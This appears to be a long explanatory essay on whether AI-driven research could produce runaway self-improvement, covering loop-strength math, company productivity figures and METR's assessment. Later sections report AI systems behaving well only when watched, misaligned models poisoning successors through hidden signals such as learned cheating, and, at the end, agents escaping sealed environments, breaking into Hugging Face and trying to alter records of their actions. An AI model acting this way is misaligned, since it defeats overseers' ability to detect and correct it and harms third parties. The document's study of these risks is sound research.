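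| Time since the start | Fixed turns of 3 months | Turns of 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4-fold gain | 2-fold gain |
| 9 months | 8-fold | 4-fold |
| 10.5 months | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| 11.25 months | 8-fold | 16-fold |
| 12 months | 16-fold | Infinite |

The shrinking turns add up to exactly twelve months, so infinitely many fit into the year. The company that ends up with infinite capability is behind for most of the year. About nine hours before the end, it has completed only ten turns.

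If every turn of the loop takes three months, only four fit into a year, so improvement cannot become infinite in a finite time. If the turns shrink fast enough, infinitely many fit into a finite time, and even adding the same small amount each turn would reach infinity. But turns can keep getting shorter without shrinking fast enough. If they take 6, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2 months and so on, each equal to six months divided by the turn's number, their lengths approach zero but their total grows without limit.

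Ord adds that an infinite score need not mean infinite intelligence. If an AI system makes one mistake in a hundred tasks, then one in a thousand, and finally none, the average number of tasks between its mistakes goes to infinity, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at those tasks. The length of task that an AI system can complete, a popular measure of progress, could likewise go to infinity while the system still lacked creativity or learned slowly.

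### Why the shortest turn matters more than infinity

Ord thinks it very unlikely that companies could bring the time between AI generations arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds, but it will probably soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stays the same. Redesigning the training of a new model takes months, and these longer loops tend to contain the most important improvements.

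Training runs of three months or more therefore appear to slow the loop considerably, but a company could reduce the delay. It could improve the same model repeatedly or, as Chan and colleagues point out, use more efficient training methods to produce a model of the same quality in a shorter run.

A company can use a gain in training efficiency to shorten its runs or to get a better model, but it can't have the full benefit of both. If training becomes three times as efficient, the company can finish in one month what used to take three, or it can train for three months and get a better model. Halving the length of a run while doubling its effective compute takes a fourfold gain in efficiency. Repeating that on every turn of the loop would use up the possible improvements in software twice as fast as keeping the length fixed.

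Ord considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would pass through several phases. Progress would first accelerate as AI takes over the work and each turn of the loop gets shorter. Once the turns reach their minimum length, growth may settle into a steady exponential much faster than today's. It would then level off as the systems approach some limit.

People could lose control of AI well before its progress levels off. If each turn of the loop took at least a week and brought a 10 per cent gain, capability could grow 142-fold in a year. If each turn took at least three months, it could grow by only 46 per cent. Growth would be finite in both cases, but only the three-month minimum would leave a government time to respond between models. Ord himself says that AI research running a constant ten times faster than today could be dangerous, even if it never accelerated further.

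### Chips and revenue as part of the loop

AI can help to increase the stock of chips, assumed to be fixed so far in this discussion, and that would relax some of the limits. AI already helps design chips and might one day run robots in chip factories. Better AI products also bring in money, which companies can spend on chips and data for the next model. More customers may also supply more data.

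Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) analyse such connected loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* According to Chan and colleagues, the paper finds that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Explosion here means growth to infinity in finite time, so the warning about real generation times applies to this result too.

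Cunningham and colleagues use the same framework to show how loops can combine. They add the strength of the software loop to the strengths of two economic loops, one in which revenue pays for training compute and data, and another in which it pays for chips for experiments and for running AI researchers. With invented strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, no loop could sustain an acceleration alone, but the total of 1.1 exceeds the threshold of 1. An estimate of *r* below 1 for software therefore cannot rule out an acceleration that includes the wider economy.

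Such an acceleration would probably be slower, because new chips depend on manufacturing and construction that take years. Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology would take decades. The revenue loop is already running, but Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors still pay for most of what AI companies spend. Investors can fund a company before its products earn anything, but they can also stop if they lose confidence.

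Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. If research needs experiments and researchers in fixed proportions, and experiments get a constant share of that capacity, research effort can grow no faster, however many AI researchers a company runs. A tenfold increase would then take about two years. That is still very fast, and a wider loop that made chips more plentiful could speed it up. But people can block a data centre much more easily than an algorithm. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

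## How much AI now adds to AI research

AI companies already use their models in research every day, and in 2026 they began to publish figures on how much the models contribute. Most of these figures give the share of the work that AI does. That share can be large even if AI speeds up the research only a little.

Suppose AI takes over a share *p* of the working time on a project and does that part *s* times as fast as people did. If people do the rest at their old pace, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

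1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share of the old working time that AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

If AI does 90 per cent of the work instantly, research goes at most ten times as fast. The last few per cent matter a lot once AI is very fast, because automating 99 per cent of the work instead of 90 raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times.

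Anthropic has already run into this limit. As Claude wrote more code, the company's engineers could not review it fast enough, so Anthropic gave part of the reviewing to Claude as well. The company estimates that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures on claude.ai.

### Code, tasks and computing bills

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These figures suggest that most of Claude's code adds to what engineers used to produce rather than replacing it. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would now merge 800, at least 640 of them written by Claude. The remaining lines, up to 160, could exceed the engineer's earlier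 100, although other automatic tools produce some of them.

The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Some of the extra work would never have been done without AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Presumably nobody would have spent four years on it, so the fixes improved Anthropic's software but didn't speed up work on its next model by four years.

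Anthropic has also tried to measure AI's share of research directly. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says the company used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. On the level below, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. The two levels together covered more than 90 per cent of the work, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of it.

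Anthropic based these ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. Such records can show who did most of a task, but not how long it would have taken without AI or whether the project was held up by something else. About 30,000 AI agents were active on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Nobody can convert that number into an equivalent number of researchers without knowing how good the agents' work was.

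OpenAI has published figures on what it spends on AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 statement that the share of research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not give the starting share, so the current share could be 1 per cent if it started at 0.01 per cent, or half if it started at 0.5 per cent. A chart reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August, or $150,000 a year at 250 working days. OpenAI presumably thinks the agents are worth the money, but spending doesn't measure research results.

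In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities, so the claim applies to the parts of research easiest to delegate.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track several quantities, including how much of their research spending goes on capital instead of labour. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that outsiders now depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. A company can publish an impressive figure for the share of its work done by AI and withhold the figures that would show how much time AI saved.

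### Tests of research skill

Anthropic gives each new model the same exercise, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the result does not mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast. But it does show rapid progress on the same problem, and the newer model is far better than people at this kind of work.

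It is harder to test whether AI can choose what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions where the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to each moment and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. The best model's suggestion was judged better in 51 per cent of cases in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

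Cunningham and colleagues list the 64 per cent among the best evidence for an acceleration, but they do not mention that Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the overall figure would be about 42 per cent. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is still evidence that the models improved, because every model faced the same moments, but the test does not show that Claude's judgement is better than a researcher's.

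In another experiment, agents ran a whole project on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. On Anthropic's scoring scale, 0 was the weak supervisor's own performance and 100 per cent was the performance of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

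Other evidence is also mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging. They cite one study in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in how AI chooses and carries out experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor's two case studies, which gave agents unpublished research questions, fit the same pattern, in which AI does best when someone else has decided what counts as success.

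Even at optimisation, agents may soon run out of easy improvements, a pattern that Cunningham and colleagues say many people have noticed. If an agent finds most of its gains in the first few hours, giving it a month will not produce a hundred times as much progress. The researchers want to know how quickly results on real problems in training language models improve with spending on agents, on people and on teams of both.

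### How much faster researchers think they are

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

People are poor judges of how much AI increases their productivity. A 2025 study by Becker and colleagues found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers less productive. Models have improved greatly since then, but the study is still a good reason to distrust quick estimates in a staff poll. In a 2026 survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below what Anthropic's staff reported. Anthropic's staff may gain more because they have better models and more practice, or they may overestimate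 their gains more.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. These estimates came from informal Slack polls, which METR regards as very weak evidence.

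Even if the twelvefold gain for each researcher is accurate, research would speed up by less than 12 times because experiments still need chips. If labour makes up a third of research effort and compute the rest, and each can partly replace the other as in the middle case of the earlier table (σ = 1), a twelvefold gain in labour multiplies total effort by 12^(1/3), or about 2.3.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

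The best outside evidence on the speed of research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined data on training, staff numbers, AI use and unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

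METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests mostly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

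The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on choices in the analysis. When METR included models from all developers, it fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

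METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, though other factors probably contributed to the first part, in late 2025. Researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. It found no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would become a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months. It had little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

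Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but because of the cuts nobody outside can check the 80 per cent figure.

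Anthropic's own public estimates had been lower. In an August report, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low. "Less than twofold" and "about twofold" can therefore describe nearly the same data. In September, the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 or more, and a later one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

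The result bears on *AI 2027*, whose multiplier covers only algorithms, about half of AI progress by its authors' estimate. If the other half, from computing power, has kept its old pace, a doubling of the total requires algorithmic progress to triple:

0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2

If AI caused only 80 per cent of the acceleration, its multiplier would be about 2.6. In the scenario, progress triples in January 2027. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi therefore thinks events are several months ahead of the scenario, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo had found that progress in 2025 was behind it. But METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to an algorithmic multiplier of 1.6 to 5, which is too wide to show whether events are ahead of the scenario or behind it.

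### What benchmark trends leave out

METR also publishes the best-known measure of progress, the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Anthropic gives about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Those three models alone are no evidence that progress sped up when coding agents came into wide use, but Anthropic says the longer trend has steepened from doubling every seven months to doubling every four.

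Whether a model appears to be ahead of the trend also depends on the success rate chosen. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend at a 50 per cent success rate, but on it or slightly below at 80 per cent. He estimated from other benchmarks that Mythos Preview would have a horizon of about 40 hours. The longest task in METR's collection took 30 hours, so the test could not confirm this estimate or detect an acceleration at the frontier, where one would first appear.

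A steeper trend would also not show what caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to "thinking" models. If people invented the method behind those models, the acceleration shows the effect of one good idea and is little evidence of how much AI contributes to research. METR's work at Anthropic is more useful because METR examined the causes as well as the scores.

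### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

If AI doubles the speed of research, that speed will not necessarily keep rising. Companies have also been buying much more AI labour, as OpenAI's figures show. If that spending stopped growing, progress might continue at the new speed or slow down.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the loop would have to be for a self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition is:

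return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

They set the return to research, *r* in the growth equation, at 1. Algorithmic efficiency had tripled each year, and research staff and experimental compute had each grown at about the same rate.

The 6.5 is a measure of how the index responds to better algorithms. Across past models, the index was about 0.065 points higher for each 1 per cent increase in training compute, and about 4.5 points higher for each doubling. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a more efficient algorithm has the same effect as more compute. That assumption may be wrong, because Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms had improved more at large scale than at small scale.

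Nobody has measured the third value, the gain in research effort for each point on the index. Given the other two, it has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent, for each improvement in algorithms to make the next one come faster. A 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the index by 0.065 points, which at that threshold raises research effort by 1 per cent. Since the return to research is 1, this just offsets the greater difficulty of finding the next improvement. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to reach the threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

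To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues started from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the benefit of AI to engineers was still unclear. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model. If AI added nothing in February 2025 and now multiplies research effort by four, as Anthropic's staff reported, then each point raised research effort by about 9 per cent, because 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. The loop would then have a little over half the strength it needs. The fourfold figure came from people using Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8, so it doesn't correspond exactly to the 16-point gain.

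An average over 16 points can also hide a rising trend. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A slight improvement in a model adds little to research if the model can only finish a line of code, but much more if it can run experiments overnight. The gain from the latest point may therefore be above the 9 per cent average, and what happens next depends on that latest gain.

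They also describe another way to estimate it, from the share of the research budget that goes on running AI researchers:

gain per point = γ × AI labour's share of research spending

Here γ (gamma) compares better AI researchers with more of them. Older data put it between 0.15 and 0.3, so one more point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers of the same quality. With γ at 0.3, the gain reaches 15 per cent only if AI labour takes about half of all research spending. With γ at 0.15, AI labour would have to take practically all of it. No company publishes this share, but the hundredfold growth at OpenAI suggests that it is rising quickly. As it rises, each improvement in AI boosts a larger part of the research.

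The writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical in September 2026, when he estimated that the loop would have to become five to ten times stronger. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. A gap that large can come from just two assumptions, how much AI helps researchers and whether that help applies to all research effort or only to the labour in it. Cunningham and colleagues say that the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that total research output rises by less than researchers' productivity.

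The cases marked "labour only" in the table below assume that labour makes up a third of research effort. The loop sustains itself if its strength is above 1.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Uplift over 16 points | What the uplift applies to | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4 | All research effort | 0.56 |
| 3-fold | 4 | Labour only | 0.19 |
| 3-fold | 2 | Labour only | 0.09 |
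| 10-fold | 4 | All research effort | 1.18 |
| 10-fold | 4 | Labour only | 0.39 |

The second and third rows fall short by factors of about 5 and 11, close to Naam's range. The fourth row uses the highest estimate of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and in that row the loop is already strong enough. The "labour only" rows seem more realistic, because better models do not directly supply more chips for experiments. But those rows still use an average over 16 points, so they may understate what the newest models add.

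In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They do not think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's later finding at Anthropic makes a strong effect of AI on research more plausible than it was in September. It does not provide the missing number, because it does not show how much of the extra speed would remain if Anthropic stopped increasing its spending on AI labour.

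### Acceleration where answers are easy to check

METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to start with such tasks and might never spread much further. They distinguish the narrow abilities that AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that make it valuable in the rest of the economy.

Recursive self-improvement needs only narrow skills. A company can use a model that is good at speeding up training code to build one that is better still at it, even if the new model is no better at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty.

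Faster progress in algorithms speeds up the growth of broad abilities only if the improvements keep carrying over to them. Suppose the loop has a strength of 1.2, so progress in algorithms is speeding up, but each 1 per cent improvement in algorithms reduces the carry-over to broad abilities by 0.3 per cent. This could happen if those abilities depend on data that better algorithms cannot supply. The total for broad abilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Because this is below 1, their growth slows even as progress in algorithms speeds up.

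The same thing can happen within AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million. If AI cuts the cost of one to a tenth, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. Further improvements to that process cannot bring the total below $50 million until somebody improves the other one. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking is cheap, such as in making finished models run faster, and less with new model designs, which are expensive to evaluate.

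Anthropic's experience with new chips shows how large the gains from AI can be when results are easy to check. In a November 2026 presentation to investors, transcribed by Willison and given while the company was trying to sell shares, Anthropic said that moving its models to a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers months, but that Mythos did it for AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. The engineers could easily tell whether Claude ran on the new chips. Anthropic also said it expects Claude to discover ways of saving training compute "entirely by itself". That would be a much bigger step, because a method that works in a small test may fail in a full training run.

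An acceleration that starts in a narrow area might spread to others. An AI system working only to raise benchmark scores could find an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, or one that lets a model keep learning while people use it. Either would help in medicine, management and other fields where practice is slow and data are scarce.

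## Would faster progress mean loss of control?

Faster progress is not catastrophic in itself. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had before. Anthropic's staff were still in charge of those models. If a company made ten years of progress in one year and ended up with a system that did what people asked and accepted correction, the result might upset the job market and the balance of power between countries, but people could still switch the system off.

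Anyone who argues that faster progress would lead to loss of control has to explain how. People might run out of time to find faults, or stop understanding the work. Models might change so much between versions that lessons from earlier ones no longer apply, or a misaligned system might pass its aims on to its successors.

### Less time to find faults

Suppose a company takes four months to notice a typical fault in a model it is using. If the company builds a new model every six months, it can fix the fault in the next one. If it builds one every month, four more generations exist by then, and each has helped to build the one after it. The company then has to work out which ones share the fault.

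This would matter less if the search for faults sped up equally, but Ord thinks recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, such as technical safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's efforts to understand what is going on.

Chan and colleagues think the imbalance depends on the field. In computer security, attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI, although defenders may still have to wait for slow organisations to install fixes. Defence is harder in biology because, although AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one person at a time. Governments would also have less time to agree to slow down or to leave some technology undeveloped.

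### People who no longer understand the work

Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they lose both the opportunity to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. Anthropic gives an example of how this could start. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, when the same work would normally have taken two or three days.

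That is useful, but an engineer who spends three days on such a fault also learns how the system breaks. One Anthropic employee said in mid-2026 that they had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

These individuals' remarks don't show that Anthropic has become worse at overseeing its models, and people may also develop new expertise. Anthropic expects that if AI took over the research, its staff would mostly move to oversight and checking. It is an open question whether they could do that well without having done the research themselves, and the question becomes more pressing as the last people who built models by hand move on to other work.

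### Larger jumps between models

A test of a weaker model is good evidence about a stronger one only if the two would behave alike. A model that cannot tell a test from real use will probably behave well elsewhere if it behaves well in tests. A later model that can tell the difference might behave well only when it expects someone to be watching, so the same test result would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use.

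If capability grows in small steps, developers may first see a model that recognises some tests but fails to hide it. A large jump could skip that stage. Ord's concern that society would miss the chance to learn from moderately powerful systems also applies to developers.

A company could keep the jumps between models small by releasing them more often, but people would then have less time to study each one. Suppose the company now releases a model every six months and its progress becomes ten times as fast. If it kept the same schedule, each release would contain five years of progress at today's pace. If it released a model every 18 days instead, the jumps would be no larger than they are now, but people would have only 18 days to study each model.

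### How a system could shape its successor

AI systems already write training code, produce training data and grade other models' answers. A misaligned system doing this work could influence the next model by adding examples to the data, rewarding answers that suit its own aims, or weakening the tests that would reveal the result. Chan and colleagues describe this as "poisoning" the development of successors. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every later one, as Agent-4 tries to do in *AI 2027*.

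To corrupt another model deliberately, a system must have aims that extend beyond its current task, and it must avoid being noticed. It must also know how to give the other model particular aims, which human developers cannot yet do reliably. But a system might also pass on its faults unintentionally.

Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated one way this can happen, which they call subliminal learning. Their study appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits Through Hidden Signals in Data*. They gave one copy of a language model, the teacher, a liking for owls, either through instructions or extra training, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer in the wrong format, which removed 23 to 38 per cent of the data according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). They then trained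 another copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student came to prefer owls too, although its training data contained only numbers.

Program code and written reasoning can pass traits from a teacher model to a student model in the same way. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that students also became misaligned after training on numbers, code or reasoning from a misaligned teacher.

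The most informative control was changing the base model, the model from which a teacher or student starts. The preference passed between copies of the same base but not, for example, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a model in Alibaba's Qwen family. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, also report that the effect disappeared when the bases differed. If the numbers had encoded a message about owls in some general way, a different model might have learned it too. The signal therefore seems to depend on how a particular model's parameters are arranged.

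A toy model with only two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows how that could work. Both start at 0. The model's preference for owls is *a*, and its answer to a number puzzle is *a* + *b*. Extra training on owls raises the teacher's *a* to 1, so its puzzle answer also becomes 1. The student starts with both parameters at 0 and learns to copy that answer. Both parameters affect the answer equally, so training raises them equally, until each is 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's preference for owls, although it trained only on the puzzle. If the puzzle answer depended on parameters other than *a*, the student could copy the answer without picking up the preference.

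Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result for models that start with the same parameters. A small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher as measured by the goal on which the teacher trained. The main idea fits in one line. Let *d* be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* be the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. If training reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs, one step of size η moves the student by η*J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is:

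*d* · (η*J*ᵀ*Jd*) = η|*Jd*|² ≥ 0

It can be zero, in which case nothing transfers, but it cannot be negative. The proof covers small steps and does not show how strong the effect will be in practice.

### How strong hidden inheritance is

Later experiments on this have had conflicting results. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA uses fewer computing resources than full training because it leaves a model's own parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on instead. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also usually disappeared when they tested the student with different standing instructions from those used in training.

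Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect after training all the parameters, though in a very small model. They also found it between models with different starting values, training data, sizes and designs, so the effect does not require a shared base, though it is much stronger and more common with one. Between copies of one model, 97 per cent of training runs raised the preference above that of every control run, typically by 35 percentage points. When the models differed in their starting values and the order of their training data, only 19 per cent of runs did so, typically by less than one point.

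A liking for owls is harmless, and an instruction can produce it just as easily. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more important traits. They made a teacher model cheat in a chess game it could win only by hacking, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model and at most 7.3 per cent for students of teachers without the tendency.

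A model can pass on skills in this way too. The same team trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training only on numbers, the student answered in French 23.5 per cent of the time when a prompt contained one of those names, and never when it contained a man's name. The French result is the most worrying of the three for a developer, because a successor might inherit a fault that appears only under conditions nobody thinks to test.

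The students in these experiments always fell short of their teachers, and some effects depended heavily on the training method. Dubiński and colleagues present the results as proof that such transfer can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does.

The risk of hidden inheritance during recursive self-improvement depends on how a company builds successors, because a shared base is important. Training a new design from scratch would considerably weaken the link between generations, while repeatedly improving the same base would preserve it. Reusing the base is also one of the main ways to avoid training runs that last for months, so hidden inheritance is most likely in the fastest kind of self-improvement loop.

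Removing suspicious text from the training data may not keep a company's model from becoming misaligned. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment can pass from a teacher model to a student even when the student writes all the text and the teacher only scores it. They also cite earlier work on realistic training in which filtering out episodes of cheating did not remove the misalignment that followed.

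Their results on repair are more encouraging. Training the models on aligned data from almost any subject or task they tested, or with an aligned teacher, restored good behaviour. But these were fairly small models that had learned to misbehave from brief training on bad examples. A capable system that was hiding its aims might be much harder to repair, if only because nobody would know it needed repairing.

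### Fifty generations

Small risks add up when a process has many steps. Suppose each new model has a 1 per cent chance of losing the intended aims, and that its successors never recover them. The chance that the aims survive 50 steps is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. Those 50 steps take more than 12 years at one every three months, but less than a year at one a week. A faster loop therefore creates the same total risk in much less time, even if no single step becomes more dangerous.

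The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally risky. Neither is likely. If a company uses the same training method each time, the method may be sound, in which case it works at nearly every step, or it may have a flaw that keeps causing trouble. On the other hand, the risk may grow as models become harder to check. All four cases below start with an average risk of 1 per cent:

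| Assumption | Chance that the 50th successor has the intended aims |
|---|---|
| The risk is 1% at every step | 60% |
| One training method in ten is flawed and carries a 10% risk at every step, and the others carry none | 90% |
| The risk starts at 1% and grows by a twentieth of its value at each step | 12% |
| The risk is 1% at every step, but a model that has lost the aims has a 20% chance at each step of a successor with the right ones | 95% |

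In the last row, developers who find and repair only a fifth of the faulty models at each step do far better than those who never repair any. But if a system learned to hide its aims or interfere with the tests, the chance of repair might fall to almost nothing just when the system became dangerous.

Vo and colleagues measured how one trait changes over ten generations. They gave three copies of a Qwen model a strong liking for owls, then trained each new generation on numbers generated by the previous one, starting each time from a fresh copy of the original model. When asked for an animal, the teachers mentioned owls every time, the first students 55.6 per cent of the time and the tenth generation 21.1 per cent. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers.

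The trait lasted but faded, losing about a tenth of its strength at each step after the large first drop. Vo and colleagues had chosen two of the three lines because their teachers produced plenty of usable data, so other lines might pass on traits less well. If good traits fade in the same way, developers will have to instil the aims they intend in every new model rather than rely on inheritance.

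The experiment also indicates a problem for anyone checking the results, because a trait can be absent from every answer in a test and still be present in the model. When Vo and colleagues removed the model's standard instructions, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls. Its internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the teachers' did. When the researchers pushed the original model's activity in the direction of the tenth generation's, the original model began to mention owls.

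Better tools may help. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method for finding and blocking hidden traits without knowing in advance what they are. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes a change to training that suppresses them without harming the student model's performance on other tasks. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) argues that using more AI-written data can make a hidden trait easier for a student to pick up, so the need for such tools may grow as developers use more of it.

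### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran about 1,200 AI agents on hacking tests, each agent in a separate environment that was supposed to be sealed off. The agents set up a shared message board and got onto the internet without permission. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and tried to alter the records of their own actions.

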